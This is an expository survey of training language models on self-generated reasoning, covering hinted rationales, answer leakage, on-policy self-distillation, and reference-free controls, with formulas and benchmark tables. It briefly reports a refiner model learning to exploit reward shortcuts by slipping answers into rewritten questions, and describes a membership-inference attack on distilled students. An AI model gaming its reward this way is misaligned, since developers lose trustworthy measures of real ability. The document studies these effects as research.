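STaR's filter checks only the final answer, and a random guess on a five-option question is right one time in five. Zelikman and colleagues collected rationales that reached the right answer by poor reasoning. In one example, the question asks where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel runs home. The model reasoned that "Squirrels are not small dogs" and correctly concluded that the answer was a tree.

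The hint itself can also influence the rationale. In some runs, the researchers left hints in part of the training data so that the model wouldn't lose the ability to use them, and the model learned that the hinted answer was always right. When asked where Billy might have been waiting for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, and therefore the answer was the train station. The filter accepted this rationale because the dataset records "train station" as the correct answer.

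How much harm this does depends on the task. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) tested STaR on logic problems that are easy to guess, and found that training on every rationale with a right answer brought no meaningful improvement. Restricting the model to valid deductions raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round, though the model still sometimes reasoned for a few steps and then guessed. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023), which introduced a related training method, found that right answers with wrong reasons did not seem to prevent improvement on most tasks. In Zelikman and colleagues' own small study, people were 30% more likely to prefer STaR's rationales to those of the untrained model, on questions both had answered correctly. So a flawed filter can still improve the average explanation, as long as right answers usually come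 with good reasons.

### Dropping the hint, and bringing it back

STaR is now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still disagree about its hinted step. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) kept STaR's filter but replaced the hint with many sampled attempts per problem. In their preliminary experiments, hinted rationales had substantially increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning, though they give no figures. Zelikman and colleagues had found that more random sampling made GPT-J worse, but it worked for Singh and colleagues with PaLM 2, a much larger model. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) adds an automatic check of the reasoning steps.

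In *Re-ReST*, a second model rewrites failed attempts using feedback on how they failed, but without seeing a worked solution. On ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, adding the successful rewrites to the training data raised the agent's success rate from 37.3% to 51.4%. Once trained, the agent works without the second model and needs no feedback on whether its attempts succeeded. The paper also tested rewriting at test time on HotpotQA. With three answers and three rewrites to choose from, the score was 36.8% when the reference answer guided the choice and 32.0% when a majority vote did. A majority vote over six answers without rewrites scored 30.8%, so most of the apparent benefit of test-time rewriting depended on the label.

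In *ExPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) brought the hint back because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Their method also trains the model on an explanation it wrote with the correct answer in view. They argue that such an explanation is easier to learn from than a human expert's because it is closer to what the model would write anyway. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems. Ordinary GRPO reached a pass@4 of 2%, GRPO with expert solutions 12%, and GRPO with the model's own hinted explanations 23%. Before this training, the model solved only 9% with 128 attempts.

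The strongest evidence against hints comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B write solutions to the same 935 mathematics problems with and without the answer in its prompt. They kept only solutions with a correct final answer and trained a copy of the model on each set. The original model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The copy trained on unhinted solutions scored 95.1%, and the copy trained on hinted ones scored 78.9%. On AIME competition problems, the unhinted copy scored 71.7% and the hinted copy scored 44.4%.

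The shorter length of the hinted solutions did not explain the loss, because a copy trained on unhinted solutions cut to the same length scored 95.0%. The model stated the final answer within the first fifth of its reasoning in 47.4% of the hinted solutions, compared with 26.6% of the unhinted ones. The copy trained on hinted solutions continued to state answers early even when it was not given the answer. It also wrote longer solutions than the other copy and ran out of space before answering on 7.4% of the test problems, compared with 0.4%.

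Surprisingly, seeing the answer caused little of the damage. Lee and colleagues kept it in the prompt and changed only the instruction. When they told the model to derive the result before stating the answer, the trained copy scored 90.7%, and with two more neutral instructions it scored 93.7% and 94.3%. The damage came mainly from asking the model to write reasoning that arrives at the given answer. Renze and Guven similarly ask the model to solve the problem again "based on your knowledge of the correct answer".

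These results can be reconciled with those of ExPO. Lee and colleagues compared hinted and unhinted solutions to the same problems, so their model could already solve those problems unaided and had almost nothing to gain from training. ExPO used problems on which a small model almost always fails, so without hints there is often no correct example to train on. Its model also kept practising without hints during reinforcement learning. A sensible policy would be to use hints only where unaided sampling has failed, as STaR did, and to ask for a derivation rather than a justification. Lee and colleagues also found no penalty from hints on multiple-choice tests, which is consistent with STaR's gain from hints on CommonsenseQA.

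### Measuring what a text gives away

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write reasoning for responses it had already seen. Telling the model to hide the answer reduced the number of words the reasoning shared with the response. But it increased a second measure, which compares the model's uncertainty about each next word with and without the response in its prompt. Peng and colleagues explain that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. Both measures fell when the model first wrote an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", and then filled it in. Training on reasoning from a refined version of this method gave scores up to ten points higher than training on reasoning written under the instruction to hide the answer.

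Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, made leakage part of the reward. They trained one model, the refiner, to rewrite questions more clearly for a second model, the solver. The refiner doesn't see the reference answer, but it earns a reward when the solver's answer matches it. The refiner could therefore work out the answer itself and slip it into the question. To discourage this, the reward includes a penalty:

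reward = correct − leak

Here "correct" is 1 if the solver is right and 0 otherwise. "Leak" is 1 if the rewrite makes the reference answer much easier to predict, and 0 otherwise. A judge model measures this by perplexity. For a reference answer y of L tokens and a question q,

PPL(y | q) = exp( −(1/L) · log P(y | q) )

The penalty applies if

PPL(y | original question) / PPL(y | rewritten question) > 5

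A tiny constant in the denominator makes no practical difference. For an answer of one token, perplexity is 1 divided by its probability. In the pencil problem from the first section, with "55" treated as one token, the judge might give the answer a probability of 0.02 after the original question, for a perplexity of 50. If the refiner writes "Subtract 29 from 84", the probability might rise to 0.25 and the perplexity fall to 4. The ratio is 12.5, so the penalty cancels the reward for a correct answer. If the refiner writes "Calculate 7 × 12 − 29", the probability might rise to only 0.08. The ratio is then 4, and the refiner keeps its reward.

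Because the measure doesn't depend on particular words, it can catch leaks that a find-and-replace would miss. In one example from the paper, the answer is 7, and a rewrite adds that the answer equals 2³ − 1. The perplexity falls from 35.81 to 2.05, a ratio of 17.5. When the refiner was trained without the penalty, scores on new problems were 0.6 to 2.2 points lower across three solvers and two test sets. Validation accuracy rose quickly, then declined, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the refiner learning to exploit shortcuts.

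The penalty has blind spots, some of which follow from the formula. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so the ratio can never exceed 5 if the original perplexity is 5 or less. A four-option question whose letters are equally likely starts at 4, and the refiner could state the correct letter without a penalty. This matters little for the open-ended mathematics problems in the refiner's training, but it would make the test useless for reflections like Renze and Guven's. Peng and colleagues use a related measure that avoids this problem, the share of the original uncertainty that the text removes:

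1 − log PPL(with the text) / log PPL(without it)

If the perplexity falls from 4 to 1, this measure reaches its maximum of 1. But a sound derivation also makes the answer predictable, so a high value doesn't prove that the reasoning was written backwards from the answer.

The penalty can also miss leaks of long answers, because perplexity averages over tokens. A ratio of 4 is not penalized, but for a ten-token answer it means the whole answer has become 4¹⁰, or about a million, times more probable. The threshold also misses some plain leaks. When Zhou and colleagues planted answers in rewritten questions, a threshold of 4 caught 87% of them and a threshold of 10 caught only half.

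The penalty also misses rewrites that solve part of the problem without making the final answer easy to predict. For example, one original question asks for the sum of the multiples of 3 between 100 and 200. The refiner rewrites it as the sum of an arithmetic series from 102 to 198 with a common difference of 3, so it has already found the first and last terms. The refiner would do the same for a real user, without the reference answer, so this isn't gold-label leakage. But it makes it harder to tell whether the solver reasoned better or had less left to do. The refiner, a four-billion-parameter model, raised the average score of a 0.6-billion-parameter solver by 7.2 points and that of an eight-billion-parameter solver from the same family by 1.7, as one would expect if it did some of the solving. However, it also raised the scores of two solvers with 70 and 72 billion parameters by more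 than three points each, and those models are unlikely to have needed its help with the arithmetic.

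## A teacher that has seen the answer: leakage in on-policy self-distillation

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). In OPSD, a copy of the model reads the worked solution, and the student receives only the copy's probabilities for each next token. Because the copy writes nothing, there is no text to check for leaked answers, as there is with STaR's hinted explanations. By April, another group had found that models trained this way sometimes cite a "reference solution" that nobody has shown them.

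### How the student learns from a better-informed copy

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on up to 30,000 math problems with worked solutions.

1. The student reads the problem and writes an attempt, which the program cuts off at 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher reads the problem, the worked solution, an instruction to understand the solution and then solve the problem in its own way, and finally the student's attempt. One pass through the network gives the teacher's next-token probabilities at every position in the attempt.
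3. At each position, the program computes the divergence KL(T ‖ S) between the teacher's and the student's probabilities. It then averages these values over the attempt.
4. The program changes the student's weights to reduce the average. The teacher stays frozen as the original model.

A language model computes a raw score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. Robert and Qader show that OPSD changes the student's score for a token v in proportion to T(v) − S(v). In the first section's example, the teacher gave "84" a probability of 0.9 and the student gave it 0.5, so the difference is +0.4 for "84" and −0.4 for "74".

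Every position supplies a training signal like this, even if the attempt is wrong or stops before reaching an answer. GRPO gives all the tokens in an attempt the same credit. For each problem, it needed eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each, while OPSD needed one short attempt. The saving is in tokens more than in time. Robert and Qader cite timings in which an OPSD step took nearly twice as long as a GRPO step on the same budget.

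Zhao and colleagues noticed that the teacher's and student's predictions often differed more on style, such as the words that connect two steps of reasoning, than on numbers and operators, so style could dominate the training. They therefore capped how much any one vocabulary entry can add to the divergence. Without the cap, the smallest model's scores fell as training went on.

| Model | Before training | GRPO, best | OPSD, after 100 steps | OPSD, best |
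|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

These are average percentages over three mathematics competitions, with twelve answers per problem. OPSD's best score is the highest for every model, but after 100 steps the 4B model had kept only 0.2 points of its gain. Ordinary training on the text of the same solutions made all three models worse, so the teacher's probabilities were a better training signal than the solutions themselves. That doesn't establish that the content of the solution produced the gain, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) and *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) both question whether it did.

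### Feedback in place of a solution

Within days of OPSD, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) proposed a closely related method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Its teacher is also a copy of the student, but receives feedback on the student's attempt and needs no solution from a dataset.

In one SDPO example, the model has to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and its program includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in its prompt, the teacher assigns lower probability to the few tokens that make the range include n and barely changes the probabilities of the rest. If another attempt at the same problem has passed, the teacher's prompt also includes that attempt as a correct solution, so SDPO can work even when the environment returns only pass or fail.

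On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO brought Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Feedback during training came from a random half of the tests used for the final score, so both scores are partly based on tests already used in training. Because both methods had this advantage, the comparison is more trustworthy than either score. After 60 steps, accuracy was 39.9% with only program output as feedback, 42.6% with only successful attempts, and 48.3% with both.

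By the first section's standard, error messages are harmless if users will also run the code. A successful attempt will not be available in use, but the student wrote it without help, so the student can at least produce it. Selecting that attempt still requires labels, because a verifier has to decide which attempt is correct. Some variants of OPSD replace the verified solution with one on which the model's own attempts agree, according to *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*. A worked solution by a stronger model is riskier, because the student might not have been able to find it.

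### Citing a solution that isn't there

*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested OPSD in this riskier kind of setting. The student was Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which reads images as well as text. The training set contained about 123,000 problems that a smaller reasoning model had failed in all four attempts. The solutions shown to the teacher came from a 235-billion-parameter model.

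After training, the student's prompt contains only the problem, with no reference solution. Yet in one answer about a sample of prices, it assumes there are nine prices because "the reference solution uses 9 values". Later it writes, "But wait, the reference solution says 'No', which contradicts my calculation", and starts again.

Yang and colleagues found that the number of these citations kept rising over 100 training steps. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The divergence between teacher and student dropped briefly, then levelled off near its starting value. When the teacher was instead a separate, larger model that was given no more information than the student, the divergence kept shrinking.

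The decline after an early peak probably occurs in other experiments too, but its speed may be specific to this one. In Zhao and colleagues' results, average scores fell by 0.9 to 2.2 points between the best checkpoint and step 100, and no model ended below its starting average. Noise alone would produce some of that drop, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually high partly by chance. Yang and colleagues used very hard problems and ran OPSD at ten times the learning rate of their GRPO runs, following the original implementation.

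### The part of the loss that training cannot remove

Yang and colleagues explain these findings with a decomposition of the OPSD loss. Take one position in an attempt. Let r be the reference solution in the teacher's prompt, and let T(v | r) be the teacher's probability for token v after reading r. The student doesn't see r, so it has a single set of probabilities S(v) for every possible r. With E_r for the average over references, the loss at this position is

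L = E_r [ Σ T(v | r) · log( T(v | r) / S(v) ) ]

Now let M(v) be the teacher's average probability for v over all references. Multiplying and dividing by M(v) inside the logarithm splits the loss in two:

L = E_r [ Σ T(v | r) · log( T(v | r) / M(v) ) ] + E_r [ Σ T(v | r) · log( M(v) / S(v) ) ]

The second logarithm doesn't contain r, so averaging over references turns the T(v | r) in front of it into M(v). That leaves

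L = I(token; reference) + KL(M ‖ S)

The first term is the mutual information between the next token and the reference, which measures how much the teacher's prediction depends on which reference it is given. The student's probabilities don't appear in this term, so no change to the student can reduce it. Yang and colleagues call the second term the ideal loss, and it reaches zero when the student matches the average teacher.

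Suppose the pencil problem has two equally likely worked solutions. One computes 7 × 12 as 70 + 14 and the other as 60 + 24. After "7 × 12 =", the teacher gives a probability of 0.9 to the number that its own solution writes next, and 0.1 to the other number. Averaged over the two solutions, each number gets 0.5, so the best student also says 0.5. The loss that remains is

0.9 · log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.368 nats

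A student that preferred "70" with a probability of 0.9 would match the teacher perfectly half the time, but its average loss would be 0.879 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). That is 0.511 nats above the ideal loss, and the student could still remove this excess.

There is nothing wrong with the student that says 0.5. Both routes lead to 84, and it takes each of them half the time. A floor under the loss is therefore not harmful in itself, and Yang and colleagues locate the harm in the individual updates. For one reference, the gradient of the loss is

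g(r) = −Σ T(v | r) · ∇log S(v)

= −Σ M(v) · ∇log S(v) − Σ [ T(v | r) − M(v) ] · ∇log S(v)

where ∇log S(v) is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of v. The first sum moves the student towards the average teacher. The second depends on the particular reference, and it averages to zero over all references. In the example, a student at 0.5 has nothing left to gain from the first sum. But the second still pushes the score of "70" up by 0.4 when the teacher has read one solution and down by 0.4 when it has read the other.

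On this account, the first sum dominates early in training and accuracy climbs. Later that sum shrinks, and most of each update is a push specific to one reference. Yang and colleagues argue that these pushes don't cancel in practice, because each update starts where the last one ended. The pushes accumulate into a learned association between problems and their references.

The account predicts leakage whenever the answer-aware teacher sets the direction of an update, no matter how much developers compress its probabilities. Yang and colleagues tested two compressed versions, one using only the teacher's most probable token and the other using only the student's. Citations of the missing solution rose in both, as they did with full OPSD.

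To explain why some versions leak more than others, the paper introduces "leakage bandwidth", the effective number of token positions at which information specific to the reference enters the direction of the update. This measure doesn't rank the versions correctly, because full OPSD has the widest bandwidth but the version that uses only the teacher's top token leaked most. The paper attributes this to that version concentrating the information in one token. The experiment does support the simpler claim that compressing the teacher's probabilities does not stop the leakage.

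They also derive a trilemma. A frozen teacher gives a stable target but limits what the student can learn, while a teacher that changes with the student gives a target that drifts. Leakage continues in both cases. Hübotter and colleagues' experiments suggest that the limited learning and the drift are manageable. With a teacher that copied the student at every step, SDPO's best accuracy was 36.1% and training eventually broke down. The best accuracy was 48.8% with a frozen teacher, and 49.3% and 50.6% with two kinds of slowly changing teacher.

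### Is the answer random?

The mutual-information term can be positive only if the reference is still uncertain once we know the problem. The pencil problem, for example, has only one answer, 55. If the teacher saw only final answers, each problem would have only one possible reference, so M would equal T and the term would be zero. The student could then match the teacher by working out the answer. This may be hard, but the theorem does not show that it is impossible.

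A similar difficulty arises for whole worked solutions, because the training set pairs each problem with only one solution. A large enough student could memorise every pair and bring the training loss to zero, although Yang and colleagues say the student can never close the gap "regardless of its capacity".

They have two replies. The first is that a question usually has several valid lines of reasoning. This is correct, but it makes the choice and wording of the reasoning uncertain, not the answer, and the pencil example suggests that averaging over valid lines of reasoning does little damage. The second is that the reference is uncertain from the "epistemic perspective" of the student, which can neither see it nor derive it with certainty. This does cover the answer. But if the probabilities describe what the student cannot yet work out, they change as the student improves. The term then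 changes during training, and the theorem needs it to be constant.

The theorem also explains the most striking symptom poorly. In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, the teacher's prompt contains the words "reference solution" for every problem, which makes the teacher more likely to mention a reference solution, whichever one it has read. Mutual information measures only what varies from one reference to another, so a tendency common to all of them belongs to the average teacher M. A student that reached the supposedly ideal loss would therefore cite reference solutions too. A differently worded prompt might remove the phrase but leave the problem that the theorem describes unchanged.

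The training set is also large enough that repeated practice on the same pairs can't easily explain the rise in citations. At 256 problems per step, 100 steps cover at most 25,600 of the 123,000 problems, so the student had probably not seen any problem twice when the citations were rising. Updates that average to zero are not unusual either. A model learning from ordinary text sees one writer's continuation of a sentence at a time, and it still learns well even though another writer would have continued differently.

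A narrower claim than the theorem still holds, and it is important. A student that lacks some information can only learn the average of what the teacher would do across the cases the student cannot tell apart. *dOPSD* (2026), which adapts self-distillation to a different type of language model, describes this average as a weak consensus of the informed teachers. It treats the case where the missing information is a rule that holds for many problems as harmless. Robert and Qader point to an older result from robotics, where researchers showed that imitating a teacher that has information the student lacks can produce provably poor behaviour. They called the shortfall the "imitation gap".

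Whether the average is useful depends on how the teacher uses the information. A student can safely alternate between 70 + 14 and 60 + 24. But if the teacher tends to write "55" straight away, the student can only copy this by guessing. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on hinted solutions also tended to give answers early. The informed teacher also gives lower probabilities to hesitation words such as "wait", which the student may need.

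*Leaky Students* gives independent evidence that individual training records leave traces. An attacker is given a student whose teacher had read the reference answers, and tries to tell which of 1,024 records, each a problem and its answer, were in the training set. The attacker has the student write new solutions and looks for tokens to which the student assigns a higher probability than any of eight comparison models that were not trained on those records. For a Qwen3-1.7B student with a larger teacher, a random training record scored higher than a random outside record 91.6% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Under OPSD the figure was lower at every checkpoint, but it rose as training continued.

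A cruder attack, which measured the probability the student assigned to the reference answer, reached only 51.6% on the student with the larger teacher. So the student had not simply learned to recite the text, and the trace was in how it wrote. This supports the idea that information specific to each record reaches the student. But it doesn't show that this information is the answer, because the student had also trained on the problems in those records, which may leave its own trace.

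### Letting the verifier choose the direction

Yang and colleagues call their fix RLSD (RLVR with self-distillation). It keeps the answer-aware teacher but no longer trains the student to imitate it. A verifier determines whether each attempt becomes more or less probable, as in GRPO, and the teacher only adjusts how much of the credit or blame each token receives.

The program samples eight attempts at a problem, and the verifier's rewards give each attempt an advantage A. The teacher reads the final answer and rates the tokens that the student wrote. Each token gets the weight

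w = T / S if A is positive, and w = S / T if A is negative

where T and S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for that token. The token's own advantage is then

A · [ (1 − λ) + λ · clip(w, 0.8, 1.2) ]

The clip function keeps w between 0.8 and 1.2, and λ controls how much the teacher counts.

In the first section, the correct attempt at the pencil problem had an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong attempt had −0.58. Suppose the correct attempt contains the token "84", to which the student gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.9. The ratio T / S is 1.8, which the program clips to 1.2. With λ at 0.5, the token's advantage rises by a tenth to about +1.90. In a wrong attempt, the student might give the token "74" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.1. The ratio S / T is 5, which is also clipped to 1.2, so the token's advantage becomes about −0.64. If the teacher gives a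 token in a wrong attempt a higher probability than the student does, the token still loses probability, but less than it would without the teacher. OPSD would raise that token's probability whether the attempt was right or wrong.

If the model's probabilities are consistent with one another, Bayes' theorem implies that the ratio T / S equals the factor by which writing the token raises the probability of the reference answer. In solving 2x + 3 = 7, the step "2x = 4" makes the answer 2 much more likely, so it gets extra credit. A word such as "therefore" barely changes the answer's probability, so it gets the ordinary amount.

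Yang and colleagues compared the methods on five benchmarks that combine images with reasoning.

| Method | What the teacher reads | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | no teacher | 51.49 |
| OPSD | worked solution | 52.49 |
| SDPO | a successful attempt by the model | 52.74 |
| GRPO and OPSD combined | worked solution | 52.91 |
| GRPO | no teacher | 53.86 |
| RLSD | final answer only | 56.18 |

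Adding the OPSD loss to GRPO lowered the average by almost a point, while using a similar teacher to divide the credit raised it by 2.3. This is good evidence that imitation was the problem. RLSD's teacher is given only the bare answer, which Robert and Qader rank as the riskiest thing to show a teacher whose probabilities the student will copy.

The size of the gain is harder to explain. Yang and colleagues start λ at 0.5 and reduce it to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps. The teacher can therefore change a token's advantage by at most 10% at the start, and from step 50 onwards RLSD is ordinary GRPO. Perhaps the teacher's early credit assignment matters a great deal, since RLSD after 200 steps also beat GRPO after 400. But each result in the comparison is a single number with no range over repeated runs, and repeated runs are especially important when the intervention is this small.

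They also claim too much when they call RLSD structurally immune to leakage. They prove that the teacher can never change the sign of a token's advantage. But an update sums the contributions of many tokens, each of which moves the weights in its own direction. Changing their relative sizes changes the direction of the sum, so information about the answer can still affect the weights, though only to a limited extent and only until step 50. RLSD also doesn't train the student to use phrases that it never writes itself, which removes much of the problem of imaginary reference solutions.

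RLSD needs labels because both its verifier and its teacher use the reference answer. Its test score is valid, as with any RLVR method, but it doesn't show improvement without labels.

### Following the teacher less where it disagrees

*DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps imitation but changes its target. Its premise is that where the teacher and student roughly agree, the student can probably use the lesson, and where they differ sharply, the teacher is probably relying on information the student lacks. The student should follow the teacher less closely where they differ sharply.

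At each position, the program measures the disagreement d with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. It converts d into a coefficient α, which is zero when the two models agree and approaches a ceiling of 0.15 as they diverge. The new target is a blend of the two models:

target(v) ∝ T(v)^(1 − α) · S(v)^α

The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results to sum to one. Because the formula multiplies probabilities, a token scores high only if both models give it a reasonably high probability.

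In the earlier example, where the teacher assigns the two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the student assigns 0.5 to each, the disagreement is about 0.10. With one of the sensitivity settings that Li and colleagues used, α is 0.148, close to its maximum, and the target for the first token drops from 0.90 to 0.87. So even where the teacher and student disagree strongly, the student still moves most of the way to the teacher's distribution.

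Li and colleagues prove that this reduces leakage, but the proof depends heavily on how they measure it. They define leakage as the squared difference between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities. DemoPSD shrinks that difference by a factor of 1 − α, so measured leakage falls by a factor of (1 − α)². When α is at its ceiling, the reduction is 28%. In their experiments α averaged between 0.033 and 0.055, which corresponds to a reduction of about 7% to 11%.

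The measure also doesn't show whether the teacher copied the answer or calculated it. The two models often disagree where the student is wrong and guidance would help most, so DemoPSD weakens useful guidance as much as guidance that leaks the answer.

DemoPSD nevertheless performed better than SDPO. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on multiple-choice science questions, separately for four fields. Average accuracy was 60.5% with GRPO, 63.4% with SDPO and 65.1% with DemoPSD. The difference between SDPO and DemoPSD was larger on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions not used in training, where SDPO finished at 46.5% and DemoPSD at 54.4%. In chemistry, SDPO reached 40.5% on GPQA early in training but then fell to 28.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while DemoPSD finished at 41.8%.

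Li and colleagues use performance on unfamiliar questions as a proxy for leakage, but a model can also get worse on new questions because it has narrowed its range of approaches. Their results don't distinguish between the two explanations. SDPO's decline in chemistry resembles the early peak and fall that Yang and colleagues observed, which is consistent with leakage. But DemoPSD also preserved more variety in the student's choice of tokens, with 33% to 98% higher entropy, so narrowing could explain the decline too.

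DemoPSD relies on the labels as well. Its teacher reads one of the model's own attempts that matched the reference answer, and the program skips any problem without a correct attempt. The answers may also have influenced the results through the sensitivity setting, which Li and colleagues tuned for each field. Their main results are the highest accuracies among the settings they list, on the same measure. In biology, another setting scored 36.88%, the same as SDPO.

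## Taking the solution away: how much of the gain came from the label

The most direct way to find out what a reference solution contributes to self-distillation is to repeat the training without it, as a reference-free control. Between August and November 2026, several groups ran this control, along with others in which the teacher received a wrong answer or the solution to a different problem. Students in these controls often improved about as much as those whose teacher had received the right solution, and some improved more.

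In the original OPSD recipe, the teacher differs from the student in two ways. It sees the reference solution, and it scores the student's attempts with Qwen3's thinking mode on, while the student writes them with it off. In thinking mode, the model writes long reasoning in a separate block before it answers. A reference-free control removes only the first difference, so the student can still learn from the teacher's thinking mode. If both used the same mode, the teacher without its solution would be the same model reading the same prompt, so it would make the same predictions as the student and the student would learn nothing from it.

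### Training with no reference

In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) took 5,319 mathematics problems and prepared six versions of each solution, ranging from the answer alone to a full record of a model's reasoning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with each version, with no reference, and with another problem's answer. They tested the trained models in thinking mode on 384 similar problems and three competitions. The table omits three versions that they used in only one training run each.

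| What the teacher read | Average length in tokens | Gain on similar problems, step 100 | Average gain on competitions, step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0 | +1.80 | +4.07 |
| Wrong answer | 13 | +1.67 | +4.14 |
| Correct answer only | 13 | +2.41 | +3.73 |
| Clean solution | 526 | +3.10 | +4.91 |
| Full trace | 4,916 | +2.38 | +2.29 |

Gains are in percentage points over the untrained model, which already solved about 80% of the similar problems. On those problems, the student with no reference got more than half of the largest gain. The clean solution added 1.30 points to that gain (95% interval 0.20 to 2.41), but this increase is not significant after correcting for the six versions tested.

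The reference made a clearer difference in SmolLM3-3B, which comes from another model family. At step 50, the student trained with the full trace scored 2.0 points higher than the one trained without a reference. By step 100, all the students had fallen below their starting score, though the one trained with the full trace lost the least. Results outside the Qwen family are especially useful because, as Robert and Qader warn, even a random training signal can raise Qwen's scores.

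Qwen's gains were largest on problems that the untrained model had failed in four direct attempts. With thinking mode on, the same untrained model solved those problems 62% of the time. So the training probably made an existing ability easier to use.

The reference solution helps even less when researchers test the students with thinking mode off. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) used teachers in thinking mode and varied only whether they read the solution. They trained each student three times and tested it on five competitions. After 100 steps, students whose teacher had read only the problem outscored those whose teacher had also read the solution by 1.4 points at 1.7B parameters, which could be chance, 15.2 at 4B and 8.6 at 8B. At step 20, the students whose teacher had read the solution were ahead by one to two points, so the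 solution may help briefly before it does harm.

Standard OPSD produced no lasting gain when the teacher, the student's practice and the test all used the same mode. Qiu and Agarwal call the main effect "reasoning arbitrage" because the student gets better at answering with thinking mode off by learning from itself with it on.

*Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* reports a similar result for Qwen3-8B. The average score on four mathematics tests rose from 35.6% to 59.4% with the reference and 60.3% without it. After training on science problems, the scores were 60.7% with the reference and 60.8% without it. The reference did improve the scores of smaller models on some competitions, three for the 4B model and two for the 1.7B model. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

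### Solving a problem and marking an attempt

To find out why the right solution adds so little, Qiu and Agarwal looked for where its information gets lost. They asked whether the teacher can use the solution, whether the teacher's token probabilities then become more useful, whether the student learns from them, and whether the student applies what it learned when it works alone.

The teacher can use the solution. On problems the model had failed all twelve times, the 4B teacher's accuracy rose from 1.1% to 64.2% when it read the solution, but only to 1.7% when it read another problem's solution. Reading the solution also made the teacher better at continuing from an attempt that contained a mistake, by 22.5 to 26 points across the three model sizes.

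Yet the teacher was poor at detecting mistakes. Qiu and Agarwal showed it 200 pairs of partial attempts, one cut off before an error and one after it, and asked whether the work was correct so far. Even with the solution, it flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the faulty attempts. At 4B and 8B, it did better without the solution. Some of its replies were unreadable and counted as wrong, which lowers these figures somewhat. A model can use the solution to solve the problem again without finding the student's error.

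The test relied on a stated verdict, which OPSD never uses, so Qiu and Agarwal also examined the token probabilities. If the solution helped the teacher detect mistakes, the teacher's predictions should differ more from the student's on wrong attempts than on right ones. In most settings, the size of this difference distinguished wrong attempts from right ones little better than chance. The measure is coarse, because a few well-placed corrections could help the student without changing the average difference much.

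Repeated practice made correct answers more frequent, with or without the solution. But on problems with sixteen confirmed failures, the trained students were still right only 3.2% to 7.2% of the time with thinking mode off, compared with 61.7% to 78.2% with it on.

In a final experiment, students trained directly on verified corrections of their mistakes. They learned to predict the corrections but were no better at repairing errors than students trained with standard OPSD. This was a small pilot with 25 and 20 test problems, and the untrained models already solved 86% to 92% of them.

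### Another problem's solution

A worked solution also shows the teacher what a mathematical argument looks like, which can change its predictions even if the argument is about something else. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, separated this effect from the content of the solution by giving the teacher a different problem with its solution and telling it that this was neither a solution nor a hint for the problem it was working on.

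On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-8B improved from 21.0% to 32.2% with the right solution and to 42.9% with another problem's solution. Both teacher and student had thinking mode off, so the mode can't explain the gain. The 4B model followed the same pattern, improving from 21.1% to 23.1% with the right solution and to 30.6% with another problem's.

Ichihara and colleagues then varied the example given to the 4B model's teacher. One algebra problem, repeated throughout training, gave a score of 31.9%. When they planted an error in its solution that changed the final answer, the score was 34.9%. A trivial example, 1 + 1, reduced the score to 5.3%, and physics problems gave 20.2%, slightly below the untrained model. So the example had to be substantial mathematics, but it didn't have to be relevant or even correct. Each condition had only one training run, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

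*Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* also replaces the correct reference with a mismatched one. With thinking mode off for both copies of Qwen3-8B, the swap raised the mathematics average from 59.5% to 67.6%. It made almost no difference on science.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. Replacing the clean solution with another problem's solution of the same length lowered their student's score by about two points. Their teacher had thinking mode on, and so did the student at test time. They also used milder clipping, which may be why an irrelevant solution can work so well.

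### How clipping turns the student away

Zhao and colleagues use clipping to cap how much each vocabulary entry can add to the divergence. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* shows that clipping can also reverse the direction of training.

Before clipping, token v contributes

c(v) = T(v) · log( T(v) / S(v) )

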